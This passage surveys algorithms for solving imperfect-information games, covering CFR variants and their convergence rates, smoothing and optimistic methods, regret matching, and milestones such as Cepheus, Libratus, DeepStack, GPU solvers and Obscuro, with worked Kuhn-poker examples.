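DCFR keeps α, β and γ constant throughout a run. Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a reinforcement learning agent on four small games to adjust these parameters during the run. The training took 24 hours on 200 processor cores. *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* (Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm, 2024) replaces the agent with a fixed schedule that takes fewer than 15 lines of code.

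Zhang and colleagues mainly change γ, which sets how heavily later iterations count in the average strategy. With γ = 2, the last 206 of 1,000 iterations make up half of the average, and with γ = 30, the last 22 do. Their schedule starts γ at a value such as 30 and lowers it gradually, so the rough early strategies contribute almost nothing and the later, more stable ones are averaged over more iterations. They derived their schedules from three small games and applied them without further tuning to 17 games, including large poker games. They report a smaller gap than earlier variants reach in the same running time, and in many games the gap is smaller by many orders of magnitude.

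Li and Huang cite a 2026 method by Meng and colleagues that uses unequal, adaptive step sizes to keep predictive CFR stable when its forecasts are poor.

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaEvolve to automate the design. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites code, and the versions that score best become the starting points for further changes. The search started from CFR+ and could change how the algorithm accumulates regrets, turns them into a strategy, and averages the strategies. The score was the exploitability after 1,000 iterations on four small games.

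The resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games after 1,000 iterations and was in the top three on all of them. The 18 include the four games used in the search. The baselines were the original CFR, CFR+, linear CFR, DCFR, PCFR+, a learned-discount version of PCFR+, and PCFR+ with the schedule that starts at 30. In the games with three or four players, CFR has no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, and exploitability means the average amount a player could gain by deviating.

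Li and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which mattered. They measured the change on the 14 games the search had not used, averaging the middle half of the results.

| Part removed | Exploitability on unseen games |
|---|---|
| No averaging during the first 500 iterations | about 100 times higher |
| Separate discounts for positive and negative regrets | about 12 times higher |
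| Prediction | about 8 times higher |
| Extra weight on positive new regrets | about 1.6 times higher |
| Discounts that adapt to how much the regrets fluctuate | about 7 percent higher |

The three parts that matter most are versions of known ideas. Tammelin's CFR+ already delayed averaging, and DCFR already discounted positive and negative regrets differently. The search set β to −0.1, which Li and colleagues call extreme. But in the DCFR formula, this value multiplies negative regret totals by 1/2 at the start and by 1/3 after 1,000 iterations, while DCFR's own setting always multiplies them by 1/2.

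WOP-CFR, a simplified algorithm with only these three parts, had about 1.3 times lower exploitability than VAD-CFR on the unseen games but about 6 times higher exploitability on the four games used in the search. VAD-CFR's extra parts had mostly fitted those four games. The 500-iteration delay is half the length of every run in the search, so it may not suit much shorter or longer runs.

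## How fast can an iterative method be guaranteed to converge?

After *T* iterations, the proven bounds for CFR and its fast variants are of order 1/√*T*, while those for several methods from convex optimization are of order 1/*T*. If both constants were 1, reaching a gap of 10⁻⁴ would take 100 million iterations at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. Still, the methods with the better bound have mostly performed worse than CFR on large games.

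### The game as a saddle-point problem

An equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall solves

max over *x* of min over *y* of *xᵀAy*,

where *x* and *y* range over the players' polytopes of realization plans. Optimization papers usually let player 1 minimize a loss, which turns this into a minimum over *x* of a maximum over *y*. At the solution, changing only *x* can't raise the payoff and changing only *y* can't lower it, so the solution is a saddle point.

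Let *U(y)* be what player 1's best response earns against *y*. For each fixed *x* the payoff is linear in *y*, and *U* is the largest of these linear functions, so it is convex and any local minimum is global. Player 2 wants to minimize *U*. Waugh and Bagnell point out that the best-response pass also gives the slope. If *x* is a best response to *y*, the vector *Aᵀx* describes how *U* changes with each entry of *y*. Any first-order method, meaning one that minimizes a convex function by following its slope, can therefore solve the game with a few tree passes per iteration.

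*U* is hard to minimize because it has kinks. Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker follows the equilibrium strategy, except that they call a bet with the queen with probability *q*. If *q* is below 1/3, player 1 should always bluff with the jack, and *U* equals −1/18 + (1 − 3*q*)/6. If *q* is above 1/3, player 1 should always bet the king, and *U* equals −1/18 + (3*q* − 1)/18. The slope is −1/2 until the minimum at *q* = 1/3, where it jumps to +1/6. A method with a fixed step size steps back and forth across the kink, and one that shrinks its steps makes slow progress elsewhere. For functions with kinks, balancing these two problems leads to a rate of 1/√*T*.

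### Regularizers that follow the tree

The kinks disappear if the best responder has to pay for extreme strategies. Player 1 now maximizes

*xᵀAy* − *μd(x)*,

where *d* is a regularizer, a strongly convex function that is zero at some central strategy and grows away from it, and *μ* sets its strength. The response then changes gradually with *y*, and the smoothed version of *U* differs from the true one by at most *μD*, where *D* is the largest value of *d*.

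A good regularizer also has to make this maximization fast to compute. Squared distance makes it slow because it requires projecting onto the polytope of realization plans. For a single decision with *n* actions, the usual choice is entropy, *d(b)* = log *n* + Σ *b*ₐ log *b*ₐ. The solution is then the softmax, which makes each probability proportional to exp(payoff/*μ*).

Samid Hoda, Andrew Gilpin and Javier Peña extended this to game trees. They put a regularizer at every information set, multiply it by the player's own probability of reaching that set, and add up the results:

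*d(x)* = Σ over *I* of *x*(sequence leading to *I*) × *d_I*(strategy at *I*).

A dilated regularizer multiplies the penalty at each information set *I* by the player's own probability of reaching *I*, then sums the results. This weighting keeps the sum convex in the player's sequence-form strategy *x*. Because that probability scales both the payoffs below *I* and the penalties at and below it, the best distribution over actions at *I* doesn't depend on it. The maximization therefore splits into separate decisions, which a bottom-up pass can solve.

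Take player 1 with the jack against a player 2 who picks every action with probability 1/2, and let *μ* be 1/6.

- Facing a bet, folding is worth −1/6 and calling −1/3. Divided by *μ*, these are −1 and −2, so the softmax folds with probability 0.73. The smoothed value of the decision is *μ* times the logarithm of the average of e⁻¹ and e⁻², or −0.23.
- At the opening decision, checking is worth −1/6 from the hands that player 2 checks, plus −0.23 from those that player 2 bets, for a total of −0.40. Betting is worth −1/6. The softmax bets with probability 0.80.

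A pass back down the tree multiplies the probabilities, so checking and then folding has probability 0.20 × 0.73 ≈ 0.15. An exact best response would always bet. The computation is the best-response pass with a softmax in place of the maximum.

### The excessive gap technique and mirror prox

Yurii Nesterov's excessive gap technique (2005), which Hoda, Gilpin and Peña applied to game trees, smooths both players' best responses. Let *L(x)* be the payoff to player 1 when player 2 best-responds to *x*. The gap is *U(y)* − *L(x)*, which is never negative. Smoothing lowers *U* by at most *μ*₁*D*₁ and raises *L* by at most *μ*₂*D*₂. If there is enough smoothing, the two can cross, so that the smoothed *L(x)* is at least as large as the smoothed *U(y)*. The true gap is then at most

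*μ*₁*D*₁ + *μ*₂*D*₂.

The algorithm starts with heavy smoothing and a pair of strategies for which the two have crossed. In each iteration it reduces *μ* for one player and adjusts the strategies just enough to keep them crossed. Nesterov proved that *μ* can fall quickly enough for the gap after *T* iterations to be at most

4‖*A*‖√(*D*₁*D*₂/(*σ*₁*σ*₂)) / (*T* + 1),

where ‖*A*‖ measures the size of the payoffs and *σ* how strongly convex each regularizer is.

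The constant depends on the ratio *D/σ*, which can be very large for a badly weighted regularizer on a deep tree. *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games* (2017) introduced new weights for the entropies at the information sets, improving the rate by a factor of order *bᵈ · d*, where *b* is the player's branching factor and *d* the depth of the tree. With *b* = 3 and *d* = 5, that is about 1,200. *Convergence analysis and acceleration of the smoothing methods for solving extensive-form games* (2023) proved that another variant has *σ* = 1/*M*, where *M* is the largest sum of entries in any of the player's realization plans. In Kuhn poker, *M* is 7 for both players. *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning* (2024) showed that giving every information set a weight of one, as in the example with the jack, is optimal up to logarithmic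 factors.

Arkadi Nemirovski's mirror prox (2004) gets the same 1/*T* rate in a different way. Matching pennies shows the idea. Each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Let *x* be player 1's probability of heads minus their probability of tails, and define *y* the same way for player 2. Player 1's expected payoff is *xy*, and the equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0.

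If player 1 adds *ηy* to *x* each round while player 2 subtracts *ηx* from *y*, their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + *η*²) per round, so they spiral outward. Mirror prox takes this step only as a trial. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using the slopes at the trial point. This changes the factor to √(1 − *η*² + *η*⁴), which is below 1 whenever *η* is between 0 and 1. With *η* = 1/2, the simple update multiplies the distance by 1.12 per round and mirror prox multiplies it by 0.90. *Extragradient with player sampling for faster Nash equilibrium finding* (2019) explains that mirror prox with squared distance as the regularizer is the extragradient method. For game trees, a dilated regularizer replaces the squared distance.

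### Predicting the next payoff

Mirror prox needs two payoff evaluations per round. Optimistic methods need only one because, like PCFR+, they use the last round's payoffs as a forecast of the next. In matching pennies with step size *η* = 1/2, they eventually multiply the distance to equilibrium by about 0.71 each round.

The proof of their 1/*T* rate rests on a bound on each player's total regret. For optimistic mirror descent, player 1's regret is at most

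*D*₁/*η* + *η* Σ ‖change in payoffs‖² − (1/(8*η*)) Σ ‖change in own strategy‖²,

where the sums run over all rounds. The last term is negative, so a player who moves a lot has less regret. Player 1's payoffs are *Ay*, which change only when player 2 moves, and by at most ‖*A*‖ times as much. When we add the two players' bounds, each player's negative term therefore cancels the other's positive term, as long as *η* is at most 1/(√8‖*A*‖). What remains is (*D*₁ + *D*₂)/*η*, which doesn't grow with *T*. The gap is the sum of the average regrets, so it is at most (*D*₁ + *D*₂)/(*ηT*).

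*Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions* (Farina, 2019) showed that with dilated regularizers, these updates split into local updates at each information set. The method is still not a version of CFR. The cancellation across players is not available in CFR, so Farina and colleagues could prove a convergence rate of only 1/*T*^(3/4) for their stable-predictive CFR.

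The 1/*T* rate holds only because both players use such an algorithm. An adversary can force a rate no better than 1/√*T* on any algorithm. Suppose one action has payoff +1 or −1 at random each round and the other has the opposite payoff. Every strategy then has an expected payoff of zero, but after 10,000 rounds the better action has a total payoff of about 80 on average, and this total grows like √*T*. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* that in self-play, 1/*T* is the best possible rate for a plain average of the strategies, even if the constant is allowed to depend on the game.

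### Average, best and last iterates

So far the gap has mostly been that of the average strategies, but there are other things to guarantee.

- An average-iterate guarantee bounds the gap of the average of all *T* strategies.
- A best-iterate guarantee bounds the smallest gap among the *T* strategy pairs. Using it means finding out which pair is good, and in a game tree every check costs a best-response pass.
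- A last-iterate guarantee makes the gap of the current pair go to zero. The solver can then drop the second table of numbers that it would need for the average.

Players who spiral around the equilibrium of matching pennies can have an average close to it even though no single pair of strategies is.

Some last-iterate guarantees are linear: the gap shrinks by a constant factor per round, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy takes the same number of rounds. In *Fast Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Ascent in Network Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games*, Piliouras, Sim and colleagues (2022) proved a linear rate for the last iterate of an optimistic method on game trees, and a 1/*T* rate for the average iterate. The constant factor in the linear rate depends on the game and may be extremely close to 1.

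The constant in a linear bound can be very large. *A simple and numerically stable primal-dual algorithm for computing Nash-equilibria* (2015) gives a linearly convergent version of the excessive gap technique whose iteration count is of order (‖*A*‖/*c*) log(1/ε), where *c* is a number such that the distance from any strategy pair to the set of equilibria is at most its gap divided by *c*. Suppose player 1 has two actions, and one always pays 10⁻⁶ more than the other. Always choosing the worse action puts player 1 as far from equilibrium as possible, but the gap is only 10⁻⁶, so *c* is around 10⁻⁶. If ‖*A*‖ is 1, the linear bound for a gap of 10⁻³ is about 7 million iterations, compared with about a thousand at a rate of 1/*T*. The linear bound is better only for gaps below about 10⁻⁷.

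### Why regret matching can be slow

Regret matching doesn't fit the argument for optimistic methods, because that argument needs strategies to change gradually. Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023), in *Regret Matching+*, found a small game in which this matters:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, player 1 plays the rows with probabilities 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6, player 2 plays the columns with probabilities 1/3, 5/12 and 1/4, and the value of the game is 1/4. Regret matching with clipped totals, the rule CFR+ uses, began to slow down after about 10,000 iterations. Over the last million iterations, its gap shrank like *T*^(−0.497), and the gap of the predictive version shrank like *T*^(−0.496).

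Convergence is slow because regret matching can change its strategy abruptly when its cumulative regrets are small. The player whose strategy is unstable still has low regret, but the changes make the opponent's payoffs hard to predict. In the predictive run, player 1's strategy kept jumping while their regret stayed near zero. Player 2's strategy barely changed, but their regret grew like √*T*. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) cites this work for the general claim that neither ordinary nor clipped regret matching converges faster than 1/√*T* in zero-sum games.

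Farina and colleagues proposed either restarting the algorithm when the regret totals get too small or keeping the totals away from zero. The second fix brings the convergence rate to 1/*T*. Both fixes need a threshold that depends on the size of the payoffs. Ordinary regret matching has no such threshold, and multiplying all payoffs by 100 leaves its strategies unchanged.

### A regret vector that never shrinks

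IREG-PRM+, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, keeps this scale invariance and still has a 1/*T* guarantee. Each player stores a vector of nonnegative totals whose length (the square root of the sum of the squares) never decreases. For example, if a player's totals for two actions are 3 and 4, the length is 5.

1. Each player computes a trial strategy in proportion to the totals, here 3/7 and 4/7.
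2. The player computes the payoffs against the opponent's trial strategy, say 2 and 0, and uses them as the forecast.
3. The player adds the forecast to the totals and subtracts the same number from every entry, choosing that number so that the length stays the same after clipping. Here the number is 1, which gives 4 and 3.
4. The player plays in proportion to the result, 4/7 and 3/7, and sees the real payoffs, say 2 and 0.7.
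5. The forecast errors are 0 and 0.7, or −0.3 and 0.4 relative to their average under the strategy just played. The player adds these to 4 and 3 and clips, which gives new totals of 3.7 and 3.4.

The errors are at right angles to the vector (4, 3), so the squared length grows by the sum of their squares, from 25 to 25.25. With PRM+, the rule inside PCFR+, the same totals and a perfect forecast of 2 and 0 would give new totals of 3.86 and 2.86, whose squared length is 23.1. The player has already benefited from the forecast, so the new regret is too small to keep the vector from shrinking.

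The inverse of the regret vector's length works like a step size. In IREG-PRM+, this step size never increases, and it decreases only when forecasts are wrong. For matrix games, Zhang and colleagues proved that the average strategy converges at a 1/*T* rate and the best iterate at a 1/√*T* rate.

In a game tree, CFR runs the algorithm at every information set, and the same rates hold if the game has a full-reach equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player's own choices rule out any of their decisions. A fully mixed equilibrium, which gives every action a positive probability, is always full-reach, but a full-reach equilibrium need not be fully mixed. No equilibrium of Kuhn poker is fully mixed, since player 1 never opens with a bet on the queen. But if player 1 checks the king at least sometimes, they can reach all six of their decisions, and player 2 can always reach theirs, so the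 theorem covers Kuhn poker. It doesn't cover a game in which every equilibrium gives zero probability to some action that leads to another decision for the same player.

The proof adds up the regrets at all information sets, weighting each by the probability of reaching it under the equilibrium. This sum can't be negative, which limits how much the strategies can move. An information set with weight zero contributes nothing to the sum, so the sum doesn't limit movement there.

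### Linear convergence of the last iterate

Zhang and colleagues saw the last iterate converge linearly when they ran their algorithms, but could not explain it. In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, Li and Huang (2026) explained it for matrix games. They proved that the regret vector's length always converges to a finite limit, so the step size converges too. The current strategies then converge to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game, even one with many equilibria.

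The linear rate needs more. If the equilibrium is unique, then close to it the set of actions in use stops changing, and the update behaves like mirror prox in matching pennies. Let *B* be the payoff matrix restricted to those actions, with the game's value subtracted from every entry. Each singular value *σ* of *B* measures how strongly the matrix stretches some direction, and the distance in that direction shrinks by

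√(1 − *η*²*σ*² + *η*⁴*σ*⁴)

per round, where *η* is the limiting step size. The last iterate converges linearly if *η* times the largest singular value is below 1.

Li and Huang did not prove that a run always ends with such a step size. In their tests on 216 random games, 184 runs had a measurable limit, and all 184 met the condition. The median ratio of predicted to measured rates was 1.000. They also constructed a family of three-by-three games in which a run that treats two actions exactly alike can settle at a limit that violates the condition. Rounding errors alone pushed such a run away from that limit, and all 240 runs that Li and Huang deliberately perturbed ended at a limit that met the condition.

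None of these proofs covers game trees directly, but a tree game can be written as a matrix game with one row or column for each complete plan. The formula worked for these matrix games even when the equilibrium was not unique. For Kuhn poker it gives a convergence factor of 0.950 per round, or 45 rounds per decimal digit of accuracy. For four-card Goofspiel, with 7,808 plans per player, it gives 0.990, or about 220 rounds per digit.

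Several papers from late 2026 drop the second payoff evaluation. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) proves constant regret with simultaneous or alternating updates. Li and Huang found the local linear rates for this version in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues studied a simpler algorithm that keeps the PRM+ update but adds only half of the forecast.

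| Algorithm, on matrix games | Rate for the average | Last iterate |
|---|---|---|
| IREG-PRM+, two evaluations per round | 1/*T* | Linear near a unique equilibrium if *ησ* < 1 |
| One evaluation, simultaneous | 1/*T* | Same, if *ησ* < 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |
| One evaluation, alternating | 1/*T* | Same, if *ησ* < 2/3 |
| Half forecast, alternating | 1/*T* | Converges to one equilibrium, no proven rate |
| PRM+, alternating | None proven | None proven |

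Here *σ* is the largest singular value. Nguyen and colleagues showed that one half is the only fixed fraction of the forecast for which their proof condition always holds. They also found a game in which the half-forecast algorithm's current strategies converge to equilibrium with alternating updates, but with simultaneous updates their gap never goes to zero.

### When better guarantees lose

The 1/*T* methods have beaten CFR+ in some experiments. The 2017 paper on entropy weights reported the first tuned version of the excessive gap technique to do so. In Farina's 2019 experiments, CFR+ converged at only about *T*^(−0.74) on one matrix game, while optimistic methods converged faster than 1/*T* on that game and on Kuhn poker. But CFR+ was still faster on games with deeper trees.

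One likely reason is that payoff differences at an information set shrink with the probability that chance and the opponent lead there. If that probability is one in a million, a softmax with the same *μ* everywhere stays almost uniform at that information set until *μ* becomes tiny. Regret matching divides each action's positive regret by the sum of the positive regrets, so it learns just as quickly at rarely reached decisions as at common ones.

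Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this explanation. Their adaptive form of gradient descent, which sets the step size at each information set from past forecast errors, performed about as well as the regret-matching algorithms.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their half-forecast rule inside CFR on 15 tree games with alternating updates. In most comparisons it reached a target exploitability in fewer iterations and less time than PCFR+. On most games it also beat the version that keeps the length of the regret vector from shrinking, and it avoids that version's extra computation. However, its guarantees cover only matrix games.

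## How large are the two-player games that have been solved?

Two-player limit Texas hold'em was the first hidden-information game played competitively by people with a computed near-exact equilibrium. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the solution, first published in *Science* in 2015. Programs have since beaten the best human players at much larger games, but nobody has been able to measure how far those programs are from equilibrium.

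### Limit hold'em

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in three stages. There are four betting rounds, with fixed bet sizes and a cap on raises. The game has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets. Merging hands that differ only in the names of the suits leaves 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets. That is about 360 times as many as in the largest simplified version that CFR had handled by 2012, and 3.5 million times as many as in Rhode Island hold'em.

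Storing the regrets and the average strategy would have taken 262 terabytes at four bytes per number. Bowling and colleagues rounded the numbers to integers and ordered them so that they compressed by about 13 to 1. They also left out the average strategy, which reduced the total to 10.9 terabytes. They stored the data on the disks of 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. One machine handled the start of the game, and the others shared the 110,565 subgames that begin after the second betting round.

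The team used CFR+, which goes through the whole game tree in every iteration. They ran 1,579 iterations of about an hour each over 68.5 days, using 900 core-years of computation.

The final strategy, called Cepheus, is the last iterate of CFR+. No theorem guaranteed that it would be close to equilibrium, but the team could check this directly by computing a best response to it, using a fast method from 2011 that takes advantage of the structure of poker. The average strategy was more exploitable, so they discarded it.

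Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), compared with 750 mbb for a player who always folds.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". A weak solution is a strategy that earns at least the value of the game from its starting position. "Essentially" means that a human lifetime of play could not reveal the remaining error. They imagine someone who always makes the best response and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. A single hand's result has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over all these hands has one of about 0.64 mbb. If the strategy's exploitability is 1 mbb, this opponent still has about a 1 in 20 chance of being behind at the end.

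The same computation bounds the value of the game at between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand for the dealer, which proves the common belief that the dealer has the advantage. The solution also settles an old argument about whether the dealer should ever call instead of raising as the first action, since Cepheus calls only 0.06 percent of the time.

### Merging hands and bets

The no-limit version of the game has 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for this approach. A program can instead use an abstraction, a smaller model of the game that can group similar hands (information abstraction) and keep only a few of the possible bet sizes (action abstraction). A solver finds an equilibrium of the model, and during play the program translates the real cards and bets into their nearest counterparts in the model.

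Merging hands that differ only in suit names loses nothing. Other mergers introduce an error, which we can sometimes bound. Suppose two hands lead to the same moves with the same probabilities but slightly different payoffs. The model gives both hands the same payoffs, changing none by more than δ, so a player in the model gains nothing by telling them apart. An equilibrium of the model is then a 2δ-equilibrium of the real game, because the payoff from keeping the strategy and the payoff from deviating are each off by at most δ. This bound is nearly useless in poker because a slightly better hand can win the pot instead of losing it, so δ can be as large as the pot.

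A more detailed model can even produce a worse strategy. For example, suppose the first model of Kuhn poker doesn't let player 1 open with a bet. In its solution, player 1 checks every card, then always calls a bet with the king, calls a third of the time with the queen and never calls with the jack. This is player 1's γ = 0 equilibrium strategy in the real game, so its exploitability there is zero.

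If we add the opening bet to the model but leave out player 2's option to call it, player 1 can bet every card in this larger model and win the ante every time. In the real game, betting every card loses 1/3 per hand to a best response, as in CFR's second iteration, so the strategy's exploitability is 5/18. Leaving out a call is artificial, but models of no-limit poker leave out most of the raises an opponent could make. Kevin Waugh and colleagues documented this kind of failure in Leduc poker in 2009.

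The problem disappears if the model simplifies only one player's options and keeps all of the opponent's. Refining the model then only gives that player more choices against the same opponent, so the player's worst-case result can't get worse. But the solver has to handle the opponent's side of the game in full.

Once Bowling and colleagues had Cepheus, they could compare earlier limit hold'em programs both by their exploitability and by how much they lost to Cepheus in matches of two million hands.

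| Program | Exploitability (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 ± 3 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 ± 3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 ± 3 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 ± 2 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 ± 3 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

A program's exploitability is its loss against an opponent playing the best counter-strategy, so it can be larger than the program's loss in a match against one particular opponent. Cepheus plays close to equilibrium and does not try to find its opponent's weaknesses, so it wins little even from programs with large weaknesses. Hyperborean 2009 used a finer abstraction, which was solved in separate fragments. It lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did, but it was the most exploitable program in the table.

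CFR-BR used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011 but searched for the strategy with the lowest exploitability in the real game. Its exploitability was almost two thirds lower, but the two programs' results against Cepheus did not differ measurably.

Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008, when its exploitability was 235 mbb. A player who loses heavily must be far from equilibrium, but the winner can be too, so a record of wins is at least as much evidence about the opponents as about the winner.

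### Solving part of the game during play

The other way to handle a huge game is to compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, called the blueprint, and then a more precise strategy for each part reached during play. The Coin Toss game illustrates the danger of this approach. Player 1 can either sell the coin, for 0.50 if it landed heads or −0.50 if it landed tails, or play and let player 2 guess how it landed.

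A naive re-solve assumes that player 1 reaches the subgame with the blueprint's frequencies. If the blueprint plays slightly more often with heads than with tails, the re-solved strategy always guesses heads, which lets player 1 average 0.75.

For each private situation the opponent could be in at the start of the subgame, a safe re-solve first computes an alternative payoff, which is what they could get there against the blueprint. It then finds a new strategy that doesn't let them get more in any of these situations. The opponent has no new reason to change how they reach the subgame, so exploitability cannot rise.

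Let *q* be the probability that player 2 guesses heads. If player 1 plays, the expected payoff is 1 − 2*q* with heads and 2*q* − 1 with tails. Suppose the blueprint has *q* = 0.4, though the correct value is 0.25. The alternative payoffs are then 0.2 with heads and −0.2 with tails. Player 1's best response is to sell heads and play tails, for an average of (0.5 − 0.2)/2 = 0.15, compared with 0 in equilibrium. A re-solve is safe only if 1 − 2*q* ≤ 0.2 and 2*q* − 1 ≤ −0.2. Only *q* = 0.4 satisfies both, so a safe re-solve can't improve on the blueprint.

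Brown and Sandholm's reach subgame solving relaxes these limits. If player 1 plays with heads, they get 0.2 instead of the 0.5 from selling, which is a gift of 0.3 to player 2. Player 2 can safely return this gift, so the limit for heads rises to 0.5. Any *q* from 0.25 to 0.4 is now safe.

Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe two ways to choose among the safe strategies:

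- Resolve adds a move at the start of the subgame, where the opponent can either take the alternative payoff and leave or play on. Any safe strategy solves this enlarged game.
- Maxmargin looks for the strategy that stays as far as possible below all the limits. In the example it picks *q* = 0.325, which is 0.15 below both of them. Player 1's best response now averages 0.075, half as much as against the blueprint.

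### Libratus and DeepStack

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em over 20 days against four professionals who specialize in the game. It won by 147 mbb per hand, with a statistical significance of 99.98 percent. Bowling and colleagues cite 50 mbb per hand as the margin a professional hopes for against a weaker player.

*Libratus* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a program with three modules. The first computes a blueprint for an abstraction of the game, using CFR with sampling. The second re-solves subgames in finer detail during play. When an opponent bets an amount that the abstraction lacks, it solves a new subgame containing that exact bet. The third adds missing parts to the blueprint during the match. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm stress that Libratus never solves a subgame in isolation, because each solution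 has to fit the blueprint for the rest of the game.

DeepStack, which Matej Moravčík and colleagues also published in 2017, re-solves at every decision instead of keeping a blueprint for the whole game. It looks only a few moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the payoffs beyond that point. Unlike in chess, the value of a position in poker depends on how likely each player is to hold each hand, so the network takes these probabilities as input and returns a counterfactual value for every hand. DeepStack carries the opponent's values forward from one decision to the next and uses them as alternative payoffs.

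In late 2016 DeepStack played about 45,000 hands against 33 professionals and won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Eleven of the professionals finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against local best response, an opponent that uses a limited search to find profitable deviations. Its winnings give only a lower bound on a program's exploitability. Local best response won more than 3,000 mbb per hand from several leading abstraction-based programs, four times what a player who always folds would lose. It failed to win anything from DeepStack, so the test found no weaknesses in DeepStack but did not establish how exploitable it is.

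### Faster hardware

CFR is hard to speed up on graphics processors (GPUs) because they are fast when applying the same operation to large blocks of numbers, whereas a tree traversal consists of many tiny steps that depend on one another. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrite the traversal as operations on sparse matrices. Each level of a player's decision tree becomes a matrix with one nonzero entry per branch. Multiplying by these matrices from top to bottom gives the realization plan, and multiplying from bottom to top gives the counterfactual values. Other matrices sum the regrets within each information set, and multiplying by the sequence-form payoff matrix connects the two players' calculations.

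A GPU version of CFR was tested against the C++ version in OpenSpiel, a research library, on seven games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, liar's dice and four sizes of Battleship. On the largest Battleship game, with 52 million nodes, the GPU version was about 4,100 times as fast. On Kuhn poker it was 360 times slower, because starting each GPU operation takes longer than the arithmetic itself.

OpenSpiel is an easy baseline to beat because its designers favored readable code and a wide range of games over speed. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses stronger baselines. Its program traverses the game tree once, stores it as flat arrays grouped by depth, and multiplies the chance probabilities into the payoffs in advance. Each iteration then runs the same series of 64 to 152 array operations, which the GPU records once and replays with a single command. When a poker subgame was made 38 times larger,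 each iteration took only about 3 times as long.

| Comparison | Games | Speedup of GPU-CFR |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Sandholm's GPU code, same GPU | All eight in the test | 30 to 80 times |
| LiteEFG, a fast C++ library on one processor thread | The four largest | 14 to 258 times |
| Kim and Sandholm's GPU code | A Libratus endgame with 36 million states | Slightly slower |

In Li and Huang's timings, Kim and Sandholm's earlier GPU program was faster than the CPU solver LiteEFG on four of the eight games, although Li and Huang present GPU-CFR as the first GPU solver to beat efficient CPU code.

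These programs solve moderate-sized games much faster, but they don't make much larger games solvable. GPU-CFR needs about 570 bytes per tree node, so limit hold'em would take roughly 180 billion gigabytes of memory. Kim and Sandholm say their method does not necessarily allow larger games to be solved, and they consider it mainly useful for testing new algorithms and solving similar games repeatedly.

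Speed matters most during play, when a program has only a few seconds per decision. Li and Huang (2026), in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, split the work of solving no-limit hold'em subgames among five processor threads and a GPU, which runs the neural network that estimates payoffs. On subgames with over a billion states, an iteration took about 50 milliseconds, 3.3 to 3.4 times as fast as on one thread. Given the same time, the program's strategy was about a seventh as exploitable as that of PokerRL, an open-source poker solver.

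### Fog of War chess, Stratego and Generals.io

Safe re-solving has to account for every hand the opponent could hold, every hand the opponent thinks we could hold, and so on. In two-player hold'em this gives at most 1.6 million combinations. In Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to, the corresponding set can contain 10¹⁸ positions.

Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro therefore ignores most of this set. It drops every position that, as far as it knows, the opponent can tell Obscuro has ruled out. It samples a few hundred of the remaining positions, builds a game tree from them, and solves it with predictive CFR+ while the tree grows. The chess engine Stockfish estimates the payoffs at the leaves of the tree.

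Running on ordinary consumer hardware, Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength and 16 of 20 against the top-ranked player. But its way of re-solving has no safety guarantee, and Zhang and Sandholm had already published an example in which an earlier version of the method makes a strategy worse. Zhang and Sandholm consider it strange to ask whether a re-solve makes Obscuro more exploitable, because Obscuro never has a strategy for the whole game.

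In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained the Stratego program Ataraxos by having neural networks play against themselves. A penalty keeps the strategy close to random play, and the penalty and the size of the updates shrink together during training. Like the regularizers in first-order methods, the penalty damps the cycling that self-play otherwise produces.

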